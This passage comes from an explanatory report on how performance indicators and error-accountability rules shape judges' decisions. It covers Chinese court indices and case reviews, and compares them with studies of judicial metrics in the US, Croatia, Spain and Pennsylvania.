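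The indices also had an advantage over a private word from the president, because judges could see them and object. Many did, and their objections eventually helped to end the system.

### Rising scores and the end of the system

Fan reports a national score of 82.92 in 2007, 85.56 in 2008, 85.72 in 2009 and 87.26 in 2010. The score kept rising after the national launch and fell very slightly in 2014.

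A higher score alone can't show whether the work got better, and neither can a rise in raters' agreement. Fan points out that courts may only have learned what the indices rewarded. For example, the share of trials with a lay assessor, an ordinary citizen who sits beside the judge, counted towards fairness and rose every year. A court could raise that share by seating more assessors, whether or not they took any real part in the trial.

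Most people in the chain also had no reason to question a good figure. Judges wanted bonuses and court presidents wanted promotion, so the people who were supposed to check the numbers gained from high ones too. Shortly before it dropped the CQAS, the Supreme People's Court complained, rather cryptically, about an attitude that treated data as everything. It never fully explained its decision, so the link between the gaming and the end of the system is partly an inference.

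*Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators* (2014), a post on Susan Finder's blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, reports that the court's Party committee cancelled performance rankings and reduced all targets to reference data, except for time limits set by law. It also told courts to stop refusing cases at the end of the year. The decision followed the court's own fieldwork and criticism from lower courts, legislators, academics and lawyers. Weeks later, The Diplomat's *In China, a Move Away From Conviction Quotas* reported that the government was also moving to end targets for arrests and convictions.

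### The indicators since then

Scoring never really stopped. The clearance rate came back as the main measure of speed, and a judge in Beijing told the Court J researchers that there was no fundamental difference. In many courts, a flashing reminder now appeared on a judge's screen when a case ran late. In late 2021, Xinhua's *China beefs up efforts in handling unconcluded cases* reported that courts had closed nearly 50,000 cases more than a year overdue in a two-month national campaign. Courts also found new ways to look productive. Gu's article on court reform, *人民法院改革取向的审视与思考*, describes courts that split single disputes into several cases while complaining that they had too many, which he calls the pursuit of "judicial GDP".

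The Supreme People's Court tried out a new national set of indicators in 2023 and brought them into force in January 2024. Most have a "reasonable range", so a higher number isn't always better. The best known is the ratio of proceedings to disputes. A dispute that ends with the first judgment counts as one proceeding, and an appeal or a retrial adds another. The national range in 2024 was 1.41 to 1.54.

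Fan studied how one local court applied this ratio. The court set a target of 1.42 for 2023, close to the bottom of the later range. Its managers then turned that target into separate figures for each judge, covering how often parties accepted the first judgment, applied for a retrial and complied voluntarily. Judges who missed their figures lost points and could no longer win honours. The range for the court had become a set of targets that pushed each judge in only one direction, and a judge might now see a party's reasonable appeal as a threat to their score.

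Less money seems to depend on the scores than before. A manager at one court told Fan that the best judges there received about 1,000 yuan a year more than the worst, and that judges tended to take turns receiving honours. Court presidents still have a lot to gain, because their promotion is closely tied to their court's figures.

By mid-2024, 23 of the 26 indicators had improved from the year before. A court worker whom Fan interviewed said that courts had produced the figures by controlling which cases they registered. At the meeting where the results were announced, Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, warned against manipulated filing, inaccurate data and rushed closures, and called for cross-checks and random sampling, according to the court's *SPC holds consultation meeting on judicial adjudication data analysis for H1* (2024).

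Besides judging cases, Chinese courts give advice, known as judicial suggestions, to companies and public bodies. An experienced judge said in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026) that courts now have performance indicators for this advice too, so they give it free and take a lot of business from lawyers.

China's Supreme People's Court cancelled national rankings in 2014, and Fan quotes a reform document that abolished ranking "in any form". But Fan found that competition over rank had returned in practice. An official who managed appraisal at one court said judges were already working to raise their figures and win a higher rank.

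The newest official scheme compares courts without a published national ranking. The Supreme People's Court cut the indicators from 16 to 11 in its announcement *梳理问题 研判态势 优简指标 狠抓落实* (28 July 2026). It promised averages for courts in similar conditions and told higher courts to assess lower ones in groups, allowing for caseload and resources. It also told courts to link case assessment to staff appraisal. The announcement does not mention a national ranking or repeat the ban on one.

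Courts can still boast about their numbers when the targets are ranges. The national figures for the first half of 2026 met every range that the Supreme People's Court had set, according to the court's *上半年数据会商，抓显绩更重潜绩* (2026). In a speech printed in People's Court Daily's *人民法院党的建设工作会议发言摘登* (2026), an official from Beijing's high court said that all of the city's indicators for 2025 had been within their ranges or better. Describing a result as better than the range suggests that some courts still treat the edge of a range as a target to beat.

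Settlements are also increasing again. Parties settled through mediation or withdrew in 47.4% of civil cases in 2025, up 7.3 percentage points from 2024, according to Huanqiu's *最高法:2025年全国法院民事调解撤诉率47.4%*. The rates of appeal and reversal fell over the first nine months of 2025. The Supreme People's Court's *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025) presents this as a sign of better first-instance judging. Better judging may explain the drop, but parties can't appeal a mediated settlement, so if the rates cover all concluded cases, more settlements would lower them even if the judgments were no better.

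## How do judges decide when they are punished for errors?

The CQAS counted how often higher courts corrected a court's judgments. Under separate, older rules, Chinese courts punish individual judges for decisions that turn out to be wrong. Judges have responded mainly by trying to share responsibility for their rulings. Some ask the appeal court for its view before they rule, some pass the case to a committee, and many try to stay on good terms with the people who will review their work.

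### What counted as an error

From the 1990s, courts across China adopted "responsibility systems for wrongly decided cases". *Black Hole of Responsibility* (Xin He, 2012), a study of one Chinese court, reports that the penalties included fines and a negative note in the judge's career file.

The Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court used to discipline judges when a higher court overturned or altered their rulings. Its president, Chi Qiang, abolished the system. He said that the definition of a wrongly decided case was unclear in practice and that fear of punishment made trial judges less willing to decide cases independently, according to *Beijing Court Announces Reform of Judicial Disciplinary System* (2006), a report by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). Chi wanted to punish illegal behaviour instead of "incorrect" outcomes. But he said that judges would still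 answer for the "quality" of each decision, which could bring back the old standard.

Chen Youxi, an official of the All-China Lawyers Association, pointed out that appeal courts often reverse rulings because the law is conflicting or unclear. Suppose two rules conflict and good judges disagree about which one applies. A trial judge follows the first rule and the appeal court follows the second. If every reversal counts as an error, the trial judge loses a bonus for failing to predict which rule the appeal court would prefer.

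Punishing judges for mistakes is a very old idea. In imperial China, officials both governed and judged, and they could be liable for a wrong judgment even if they weren't at fault. Their colleagues could share the punishment. *The long march to professionalizing judicial discipline in China* (Finder, 2021) draws on the legal scholar Carl Minzner's research to connect this tradition with modern court regulations. Regulations from 2009, for example, allow courts to punish judges jointly for a collective decision that breaks the law.

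Even a ruling with no legal mistakes could ruin the careers of the court's leaders if it led to a sit-in, a public demonstration or a death.

### Asking the appeal court first

In China, a judge who fears a reversal can ask the higher court how to rule. In a request for instructions (*qingshi*), the lower court describes an undecided case, in writing or orally, and then rules according to the reply. *The Case-Instructing System in Chinese Courts* (China Justice Observer, 2018), which summarises an article by the law professor Wan Yi, notes that the court that replies is usually the one that would hear an appeal.

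Suppose a supplier sues a shop for an unpaid bill, and the judge isn't sure that the contract is valid. The judge asks the appeal court, which says it is. The judge orders the shop to pay, and the shop appeals. The appeal judges must decide whether their own court's advice was right. The court gave that advice without hearing the shop's side, and the shop may not know about it. Wan concludes that this makes the right of appeal illusory.

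A Chinese judge can ask the appeal court for its answer before ruling, whereas the worker in Prendergast's theory had to guess the manager's. Suppose a judge has 20 difficult cases in a year and would have five reversed if deciding alone. If the judge asks first in all 20, there may be no reversals. The judge's record looks perfect, but nobody has checked the appeal court's answers. A rater who could message the auditor before answering would get a perfect agreement score in the same way.

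Judges also lobbied the higher court after ruling. Chen, a lawyer, told a Chinese newspaper that judges commonly sought guidance in advance and would then "run to appeals courts" to argue against a reversal. He said they did this because reversals affected their bonuses and benefits, but he gave no figures for how often it happened.

Judges also ask higher courts for guidance for reasons other than fear of punishment. Judges in the lowest courts hear most of the new and difficult cases and tend to have less professional training than the judges above them. The law is sometimes ambiguous or doesn't cover a case. When the Supreme People's Court publishes a formal reply, that reply binds courts nationwide, so one judge's question can settle a point of law for all of them. The practice would probably exist without penalties for error, but the penalties give judges a reason to ask even when they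 could work out an answer themselves. Each request also takes time, especially if the higher court refers the question further up.

### Letting a committee decide

A judge can also share responsibility inside the court. Each Chinese court has an adjudication committee, made up mostly of the court's leaders, which can decide a case without holding a hearing. Xin He studied the committee of a court in a poor part of Shaanxi province, reading the handwritten minutes of all its 2009 meetings and interviewing five judges. The committee handled 430 cases in 46 meetings, spending about 20 minutes on each case. The judge in charge of a case reported the facts, proposed a decision and answered questions, but took no part in the discussion.

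| | Civil cases | Criminal cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases the court handled | 1,401 | 375 |
| Cases the committee reviewed | 48 | 363 |
| Judge's proposal upheld | 58% | 55% |
| Judge's proposal changed | 8% | 41% |

The remaining cases mostly had other outcomes, such as a request for instructions, which the committee made in seven of the 48 civil cases.

Few of the civil cases were legally difficult. In one, a woman wanted a divorce and her husband threatened to kill her and their child if she got it. The judge refused her first petition. She filed again six months later, when courts would customarily grant a divorce, but the judge didn't feel comfortable granting it and proposed a second refusal to the committee, which agreed. The judge and the committee might have been blamed if they had allowed the divorce and the husband had carried out his threat, but nobody was likely to lose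 points for the harm of keeping the woman married to him.

One judge said in an interview that a judge who decides alone is fully liable, while each member of a panel of three bears a third of the liability. In practice, the committee seems to have borne almost no liability. Its members didn't sign the minutes and rarely voted, and according to an interviewee, none had been penalized since the 1990s for what they said in its meetings. They also had little reason to improve on a judge's proposal, because a member whose new idea turned out badly would lose face. If the judge's own idea turned out badly, they could say that the judge knew the case best.

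In criminal cases, court rules sent almost every case to the committee, and it made many more changes, altering the judge's proposal in 148 cases. In 51 of these it changed only the fine, and it raised the fine every time. If the committee had been correcting ordinary mistakes, it should have lowered some fines.

Judges gave Xin He two explanations for the increase in fines. The committee wanted to show that it was doing something, and a higher fine within the legal range could never count as a wrong decision, while leniency could look like the result of a bribe. This is the pattern expected of defensive decisions. But the court was also short of money and relied on fines for income, so we can't tell from the minutes how much of the increase came from fear of blame.

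The committee often deferred to the court president. Of the 148 changes, 135 largely followed the president's suggestion. One experienced judge said that members changed their positions when they realised the president disagreed. The president could decide a case in the committee's name without being personally accountable for it.

Most of the judges interviewed said that they studied their cases carefully before reporting to the committee because court leaders would question them. They also tried to work out what the powerful members wanted. The experiments on accountability found that people think more carefully under some conditions and move towards the views of a known audience under others, but the committee meeting seems to have encouraged both.

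Xin He's figures come from one court in one year. Committees at other courts did much less. For example, the committee at a court in Chongqing reviewed only 10–20% of criminal cases.

### Responsible for life

In 2014 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership announced that judges would answer for their cases for life, even after retiring or moving to another job. A 2018 amendment to the law on courts wrote this into statute. At the same time, judges gained more freedom. Until then, they often needed a superior's approval to issue a judgment, which let court leaders and local officials press for the result they wanted. Under the new policy, the judge who hears an ordinary case signs the ruling and takes responsibility for it. Court leaders may ask for a report on certain major cases but may not change the decision, according to China Justice Observer.

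The formal threshold for punishment is fairly high. Under the Judges Law of 2019, a judge can be disciplined for a wrong judgment if they broke the law intentionally, or if their gross negligence caused serious consequences. A committee on which judges hold at least half the seats gives an opinion on whether this happened, and the accused judge can present evidence. The judge's own court then decides the penalty. Finder found that judges still worried about how far their responsibility extended and how unclear the standards were, which two writers compared in an article to the sword of Damocles.

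Judges can get into trouble for much less than gross negligence. For *Pressures on Chinese Judges under Xi* (2021), Xin He interviewed 17 judges and three former judges. Litigants had complained about typing errors, inaccurate records of their statements and interruptions by judges, and every complaint required an official reply. Judges also answered for mistakes by their assistants and clerks. The reforms reduced the number of judges, and some older judges chose not to seek one of the remaining posts because they didn't want the pressure of handling cases.

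### How one court reviewed its judges

Most judges encounter lifelong accountability through case review. Two researchers obtained the reports of 169 reviews from 2020 to 2022 at a suburban court they called Court T. They also interviewed a vice-president, a division head and three ordinary judges there. Most of the reviews concerned judgments that had been changed or sent back for a new trial by a higher court they called Court G.

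A review had several steps:

1. Court G gave a preliminary view on whether the first judge had made a mistake.
2. Court T appointed three or four of its judges to study the file, and the judge in question could submit a written defence. Most didn't. Those who did always disagreed with Court G's assessment.
3. A review committee, led by a vice-president, considered their report and made a recommendation.
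4. Court T's adjudication committee made the final decision. The court sent it to the judge and circulated it internally in a quarterly report.

The reviewers worked mainly from the file and rarely looked for new facts. They gave one of five grades, and the judge lost points for any grade but the best. Losing points reduced the judge's year-end bonus and chance of promotion. In many urban courts, a judge earned one point for closing 100 cases without a reversal or an order for a new trial. The last column of the table uses that rate.

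| Grade | Points lost | Cases needed to earn them back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Flaw | 0.1 | 10 |
| Major flaw | 0.5 to 1 | 50 to 100 |
| Error | 2 | 200 |
| Major error | More than 2 | More than 200 |

A single major flaw could cancel the credit for 100 cases. For a judge who closes 300 cases a year, an error would cancel eight months' credit.

Judges have a strong reason to avoid risk under this scoring. A judge earns 0.01 points for a case that closes without trouble and loses a full point for a serious major flaw, so a judge can expect to lose points on any ruling with more than about a 1% chance of that penalty. Settlements are usually safer, but they can also get a judge into trouble. One judge recalled Ma Ruizhi, a judge in Hebei province who had successfully mediated a loan dispute. The parties had hidden evidence to harm someone else, and prosecutors charged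 Ma with abuse of power in 2013. She was eventually cleared.

### Mistakes that are easy to see

One of Court T's judges, whom the researchers call Deng, misspelt the name of a plaintiff, Zheng Congjian, by replacing the middle character with one that sounds the same and looks similar. The plaintiff's identity card was in the file, so the reviewers could prove the mistake in seconds. They noted that it was a first occurrence and graded it a major flaw.

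Another judge, Fu, ruled that a defendant didn't have to repay a penalty of two million yuan. The appeal court reversed the ruling and criticised Fu for misunderstanding the type of payment. Court T's reviewers attributed the reversal to "differing interpretations" and took no points off. They may have been right, since judges can reasonably disagree about a contract. But the two cases show that, under error accountability, a court can punish a small, obvious slip more heavily than a disputed decision about a large sum. A judge with too many cases would therefore gain more by checking names than by thinking longer about a hard point of law.

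Fu's defence also shows that judges were still consulting higher courts informally. Fu told the reviewers that he had sought approval from the provincial-level high court before ruling, spoken to an intermediate court and then asked the high court again. His ruling was reversed anyway. The consultations may have helped him in the review, although the reviewers gave a different reason for clearing him. A judge's written defence is firmer evidence of such consultations than a general remark in an interview.

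### Sparing a colleague

Court G found a mistake in more than 60% of the 169 cases. Court T didn't have to accept these findings. It accepted ten of 11 in 2020, but only about 60% of 29 in 2021, when it graded the others "not wrong".

Judges explained that reviewers often knew the colleagues they were reviewing and had worked on cases with them. They didn't want to cost a colleague a bonus, especially one who might later review them.

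The reports are consistent with this. Court T disagreed with Court G only when Court G had found a mistake, so its disagreements always helped its own judges. In one case, the reviewers accepted that the appeal court had applied the law correctly but still cleared the judge because standards varied across the city. In other cases, though, they criticised judges for departing from the higher courts' standards.

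But Court G's findings weren't neutral either, because it was grading judges whose decisions it had just changed. In one case, a trial judge, Zhang, ordered a couple to pay a builder about one million yuan. The appeal judge halved the amount and, according to Zhang, mentioned that the couple had objected strongly. Court G then said that Zhang had made a mistake, but Court T found that Zhang had followed the law and that the reduction lacked a firm legal basis. Some of Court T's other disagreements with Court G may also have corrected unfair findings. Reviewers also didn't become steadily more lenient. Court T recorded no errors in 2021, only flaws, but it found errors in 13 cases in 2022.

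Raters who audit each other's work could face the same temptation to be lenient. An employer that saw few corrections might then conclude that its raters had become more accurate.

### Depending on seniors

Before the reforms, senior judges could influence a ruling by refusing to approve it. They now have less say before a judgment, but if a ruling is reversed, the adjudication committee can decide whether the judge made an error or was "not wrong". A judge may therefore want the goodwill of senior colleagues long before any reversal.

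In interviews, many judges said they believed that reviewers treated cooperative colleagues more gently than those who seemed unmotivated, even for the same mistake. The researchers didn't test this by comparing the grades of popular and unpopular judges. The belief could affect rulings even if it were false. A judge who thinks a reputation for being difficult will lower their grade has a reason to avoid one, even without instructions from a senior colleague.

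The researchers also contacted judges at 15 other courts and found that case review had become routine at every level, although the grades and penalties varied. This suggests Court T's procedure is fairly ordinary, but the detailed results come from Court T alone, so they don't show whether its pattern of leniency is common.

### What the rules were meant to stop

Error accountability is a response to serious problems. A wrongful conviction can put an innocent person in prison, and under weaker rules the judge responsible might retire or change jobs before anyone discovered it. Supporters of lifelong responsibility promise to prevent such cases by ensuring that judges can't escape the consequences. Careless work also happens in ordinary cases. At Court T, the review found that a judge had ordered a spa to refund a customer for cosmetic treatment without checking whether the staff were qualified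 to provide it.

Chinese courts also had a real corruption problem. Between 2013 and 2017, they sanctioned 5,959 judges and other court staff for misusing their powers over trials or enforcement and sent 976 of them to the criminal justice authorities, according to figures Finder compiled from official reports. In Shaanxi, several judges told Xin He that reduced and suspended sentences had set prices.

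Judges now have more control over their own decisions. By official estimates, trial judges or panels sign more than 98% of rulings without further supervision. The judges interviewed for Xin He's later study also said that improper interference had fallen noticeably. In one coastal court, a senior official approached a judge about a case involving his son's law firm. She refused, and he arranged a complaint against her. The court investigated and removed him from his post. It also publicly criticised the judge for failing to record his approach, even though she had refused him.

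The fall in interference can't be credited to lifelong responsibility alone, because the government had also told judges to record improper approaches, restricted what court leaders could do and run a large anti-corruption campaign. But personal liability can change how an official makes a request. At a court in a poorer region, a vice president passed on a plea from the president of the court above, whose relative was being sued for unpaid wages. He told the judge to see what she could do and added, "Don't get your fingers pinched." Xin He reads this as a warning to stay within the law and a reminder that the judge would bear the responsibility herself.

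## Do performance measures change judges' decisions in other countries?

Outside China, some courts have applied a measure more strongly to some cases than to others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. Most of these studies found that judges worked faster or closed more cases. Evidence about the quality of their decisions is scarcer and usually comes from appeals.

| Judges | Measure | What a judge can lose | Speed or output | Quality |
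| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal judges | Public list of overdue motions | Reputation | Faster | Probably somewhat worse: higher courts upheld fewer rulings |
| Croatian judges | Yearly quota with monthly checks | Promotion or, in serious cases, the job | A surge at the end of each month | Possibly worse: more appeals |
| Spanish judges | Output benchmark | Part of their pay | Higher on average | Little evidence |
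| Pennsylvania trial judges | Public vote every ten years | The job | No evidence | Harsher sentences before a vote, with no agreed standard of the right sentence |
| US immigration judges | Individual quotas from 2018 to 2021, court-wide targets since 2025 | The job | Record output in 2026 | More asylum denials, for several possible reasons |

### A public list of late judges

US federal judges have life tenure and constitutionally protected salaries, so nobody can fire them or cut their pay for being slow. But under a 1990 law, the Civil Justice Reform Act, the federal courts publish a report twice a year that names judges with overdue work. This "six-month list" covers motions that have waited more than six months and civil cases more than three years old. The September 2018 edition, U.S. Courts' *CJRA Table 8* (2019), runs to 2,257 pages. It lists each late motion under the judge's name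 with a short explanation, such as "Complexity of Case". Judges with nothing overdue appear with a zero.

The reports show what is still pending on 31 March and 30 September, and judges get 30 days' grace on motions, so the time a judge has to rule on a motion depends on when it was filed. A motion for summary judgment, for example, asks the judge to decide a case without a trial because the important facts aren't in dispute. If a lawyer filed one on 29 August 2011, the judge had until 31 March 2012, about seven months, to rule on it before it appeared in a report. Filing it two days later gave the judge until 30 September 2012, about 13 months.

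A two-day difference in filing date has nothing to do with how hard a case is, so the two groups of motions should be similar. If judges decide the first group sooner, the list is the likely reason. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

*The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) uses the records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a hand-coded sample of summary judgment motions. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before each six-month list. On average, the list shortened the wait for a decision on a motion by 10 to 30 days.

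It also made some motions slower. Judges put off those with the most distant deadlines, presumably to make room for urgent ones. A motion that had already missed a deadline could also become less urgent, because the judge's name would not appear again for six months. According to Suja Thomas's 2018 review of an earlier draft of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, about 20% of the August motions that missed the March list then waited until the last three weeks before the September one. The three-year limit on whole cases had no effect on speed, probably because judges already finished most cases within that time.

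Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied the same list with far more motions. He used regression discontinuity, comparing motions filed just before a cut-off date (1 March or 30 August) with motions filed just after it. Judges took 5.4 months on average to decide a motion, and having six more months before the deadline added about 0.76 months (14%, or roughly 23 days). The detailed estimates are in an appendix to *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), an earlier version of the article.

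The comparison passed most of the checks that Petkun ran on it. Lawyers might time their filings to get an early or late deadline, but leaving out motions filed within 18 days of a cut-off barely changed the result. He also tried four false cut-offs, each one or two months from a real date. Three showed no clear effect, and the fourth showed a small one in the opposite direction. The two groups of motions did differ, though. Among those filed after the cut-off, the share of prisoners' rights cases was about two percentage points lower, and the judges were a few months younger.

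The 14% figure compares the motions most exposed to the list with those least exposed. To work out the time saved across all motions, Petkun estimated how long judges would have taken without the list. He used motions with at least 390 days to go, assuming that such a distant deadline hardly affects a judge until it gets close. He fitted a smooth curve to their decision dates, leaving out the period from 15 days before the deadline to 95 days after it, when the rush distorts the pattern. Comparing that curve with judges' actual decisions gave an overall time saving of about 4%. He describes the assumption behind this estimate as relatively strong.

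Some of the time saved on motions was also lost later in the case. *Nudges for Judges* found that judges decided the motions with the longest deadlines about 0.6 months later than those with the shortest, but the cases ended only 0.2 to 0.5 months later.

Judges respond to the list even though their jobs are guaranteed. One judge told de Figueiredo and colleagues that no judge likes being on this "report of shame". Petkun found larger effects among younger, non-white and female judges. Younger judges have more time left to win promotion to a higher court, which may explain the difference by age, but not the differences by race and sex.

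### Did the rulings get worse?

In the draft that Jotwell reviewed, cases that judges closed in the weeks of the list were 40% more likely to come back from the appeal court for further work, and eligible cases decided near the deadline were 18% more likely to favour the defendant. The abstract of the published article gives neither figure, but reports "suggestive evidence" that judges may be making more errors. At least one other estimate changed between the two versions. The draft put the average saving at 10 to 40 days, and the published article puts it at 10 to 30. The 40% and 18% figures are therefore best treated as provisional.

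Petkun's published article reports that higher courts were more likely to reverse decisions on the motions most exposed to the list. This is the strongest evidence that the list lowered quality, but earlier results were less clear. His 2020 doctoral thesis, *Essays on the law and economics of public institutions*, used nearly 500,000 motions and found "only mixed evidence" of an effect on quality. A year later, *Nudges for Judges* found that judges with more time had more of their rulings upheld on appeal, but the rate of reversals barely changed in most estimates.

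Affirmances and reversals can change independently because many appeals end in neither. Higher courts affirmed the ruling in 45% of the appeals in the 2021 version and reversed it in 7%. If hurried rulings led to more partial corrections, for example, affirmances could fall without a rise in outright reversals.

The effect is also modest. In *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance*, six more months raised the affirmance rate by three or four percentage points in most versions of the test. The effect disappeared when Petkun used only motions filed within a week of the cut-off, although that test had the least data. The small differences between the two groups of cases could hardly explain a gap of 23 days, but they could more plausibly explain a gap of three points. The list probably made some rulings worse, though by much less than the draft's 40% suggests.

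Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year* reached a more reassuring conclusion using court records from Docket Alarm, a legal data service. Decisions spiked on 31 March and 30 September, as the other studies would predict, but the outcomes looked much the same. In September 2022, judges granted 52% of motions and denied 29%, compared with 53% and 32% in the preceding months.

These figures don't contradict Petkun's, because he also found no clear change in how often judges granted or denied motions. If a careful judge would grant 52 of 100 motions, a hurried judge who wrongly grants five and wrongly denies five will still grant 52, and only the appeals might show the errors. Law Street Media didn't look at appeals or adjust for judges choosing which motions to finish in September.

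The stable outcomes count against the draft's claim that haste favours defendants. Defendants file most summary judgment motions, so if judges under pressure favoured defendants, the share of motions granted should rise near the deadline.

### Quotas with a monthly check

Croatian judges face harsher consequences for working slowly. The justice ministry assigns points to each type of case and sets a yearly target, equal to about 165 standard cases for a judge in a municipal civil court. Court presidents check each judge's progress every month. A judge who repeatedly falls below 80% of the target can lose the job, while one who exceeds the target has a better chance of promotion.

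In *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, Chen and Nagarathinam examined 4.1 million civil and commercial suits that Croatian judges decided between 2010 and 2016. Judges closed about twice as many cases on the last day of a typical month as on an average day, and about 60% more than average on the day before. In the last ten days of the month, they also decided cases sooner after the final hearing. Parties appealed about 4.7% of these decisions, compared with a usual rate of about 4.3%.

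Four extra appeals per thousand decisions is a small difference, and an appeal shows only that somebody was unhappy with the ruling. The judges also chose which cases to finish at the end of the month, unlike the US judges, whose deadlines depended on a filing date. Chen and Nagarathinam argue that a judge who needed points would pick easy cases, which people appeal less often, so the true effect of haste should be larger than their estimate. But their comparison apparently doesn't adjust for whether a case ended in a judgment or a settlement. If judges finished more full judgments at the end of the month, appeals would rise even if the judgments were no worse than usual.

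Defendant companies that received a ruling at the end of the month later earned about a third less profit than those that received one earlier. This is the study's largest estimate and the hardest to believe. The two groups' profits had not been diverging in the year before, but a few days' haste seems unlikely to do so much damage when it led to so few extra appeals. Some difference between the companies that the researchers couldn't measure may be responsible.

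The Croatian system also scores judges on how many of their rulings survive an appeal, so it measures quality as well as output. But a judge who is short of points finds out within a month, while the reversal rate covers several years and barely changes after one hurried ruling. An employer that counts a rater's items daily and audits a sample once a quarter would likewise give feedback on output much sooner than on quality.

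Two studies of workload make it more plausible that haste affects decisions. In 2012, for reasons unrelated to judges' performance, Israel appointed six senior registrars in two of its six magistrates' court districts, which reduced the number of civil cases per judge there. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, found that judges in those districts put more work into each case and that plaintiffs won more often. Ash and MacLeod (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, found that judges on US state supreme courts wrote better-researched opinions when they had more time, and that later judges cited these opinions more. Neither study tested the effect of scoring judges, but they suggest that many judges use extra time to do better work, and that a target would make their work worse if it took that time away.

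### Bonuses for Spanish judges

In 2004, Spain began paying judges bonuses for output. The council that governs its judges worked out how long each type of task should take and set a benchmark for each post. Judges who exceeded the benchmark by 20% received a 5% bonus. Bagues and Esteve-Volart found in *Performance Pay and Judicial Production* that more judges passed the threshold and average output rose, but the most productive judges cut their output significantly.

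Bagues and Esteve-Volart think the bonus may have weakened these judges' own motivation. A judge who had been doing 50% more than the benchmark out of professional pride now learned that 20% more counted as excellent. The flat bonus can't explain the drop by itself, because judges had earned nothing for the extra work before 2004 either. The judges may also have worried that the council would raise the benchmarks if too many of them beat them easily.

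These results cover how much work judges did, but not its quality. *La perniciosa influencia de las retribuciones variables de los jueces* (Doménech Pascual, 2008) addressed a rumour among Spanish lawyers that the scheme was changing the rulings themselves. Judges who fell below 80% of the benchmark through their own fault could also lose some of their fixed pay, so both strong and weak performers had a reason to keep track of their credits. If a judge can dismiss a claim on a technicality in an hour or hear it properly over two days for nearly the same credit, the judge has a reason to find a technicality. Doménech Pascual built a theoretical model of such distortions and compared it with some data, which suggested that the rumour had some basis. This evidence is weaker than that from the American studies of appeals.

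Spain's Supreme Court struck down the 2003 pay law because it violated judicial independence, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts. A new bonus followed in 2008, and the judges' association successfully challenged that too, arguing that the metrics didn't accurately reflect the quality of a judge's work.

### Elected judges and the mistake that voters notice

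In most American states, trial judges have to win elections to keep their jobs. Elections are a crude measure of a judge's performance, because voters know almost nothing about most rulings. Huber and Gordon argued in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004) that this ignorance makes judges harsher, because voters are much more likely to hear about a sentence that was too short than one that was too long.

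Suppose a judge gives a robber two years, and he robs someone else soon after his release. The newspapers may report it, and the victim's family or a police union may blame the judge. If the judge gives him six years when two would have been enough, nobody will know that he would have stayed out of trouble if released after two. He may complain, but nearly all convicted people say their sentences are too long. Huber and Gordon mention a Chicago judge who lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.

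Huber and Gordon tested the theory in Pennsylvania, where trial judges run unopposed every ten years and voters decide only whether to keep them. Few judges lose such votes, so if elections affected judges even there, they would probably do so elsewhere. The data covered 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. For each sentence, they recorded how far the judge was through the ten-year term and the minimum time the defendant had to serve before parole. They adjusted for the state's recommended sentence, which reflects the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, and for other facts about the case.

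Huber and Gordon estimated that judges who were about to face voters gave sentences 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than judges who had just won a term, a difference equal to 24% to 37% of the median sentence. The lowest estimate came from comparing each judge only with the same judge at other times. Across all the cases, they attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to the approach of elections.

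Several other explanations fit less well:

- Judges might become harsher with experience. The effect was smaller after adjusting for years on the bench, at 1.5 to 2.4 months, but it didn't disappear.
- Prosecutors might push for longer sentences before their own elections. But prosecutors serve four-year terms, and judges in the same county come up for a vote in different years.
- Courts might assign more serious cases to judges late in their terms. In Philadelphia, which assigns these cases largely at random after a judge's first few years, the effect was still there.

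Two findings by Huber and Gordon suggest that judges were not simply moving towards what voters want. If they had been, lenient judges should have become harsher as an election approached, and unusually harsh ones more lenient. Huber and Gordon estimated that even the harshest judges added about two and a half months, though they could only infer harshness roughly, from a judge's age, sex and experience as a prosecutor. They also found the largest effect in the most liberal counties, where voters were presumably the least eager for long sentences. If judges had been adjusting to local opinion, the effect should have been largest in conservative counties.

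This seems to be defensive decision-making, but it isn't clear evidence of worse decisions. Huber and Gordon point out that judges may be too harsh before an election or too lenient after one, and the data aren't enough to tell which. But judges gave longer sentences for the same crime because of the date of an election, and that inconsistency is hard to defend whatever one thinks the right sentence is.

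Huber and Gordon doubt that replacing voters with a governor or an expert commission would necessarily solve the problem, but better information might help. They cite an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper report of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient.

### Quotas and dismissals in immigration courts

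US immigration judges, who decide whether the government can deport someone, have much less protection than other federal judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026) describes them as executive branch employees whom the attorney general appoints. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department.

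In October 2018 EOIR began to score immigration judges individually. For a satisfactory rating, a judge had to complete 700 cases a year, keep the rate at which the appeal board sent cases back below 15%, and meet at least half of six time targets, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*. Like the Chinese indices, the plan both rewarded speed and penalised reversals. EOIR dropped it in October 2021. The quotas' effect is hard to measure because they applied nationwide from the same date, which left no similar group of judges without quotas for comparison.

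Judges' output was high even after the quotas ended. EOIR's acting director calculated in a September 2025 memo, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), that judges completed an average of about 958 cases each in 2024, and took this as proof that critics had been wrong to call 700 unrealistic. The average does show that judges could reach 700 without a personal quota, but not whether they gave each case enough time. It also counts very different work as "completed" cases, from ending a case early to ruling on a disputed asylum claim.

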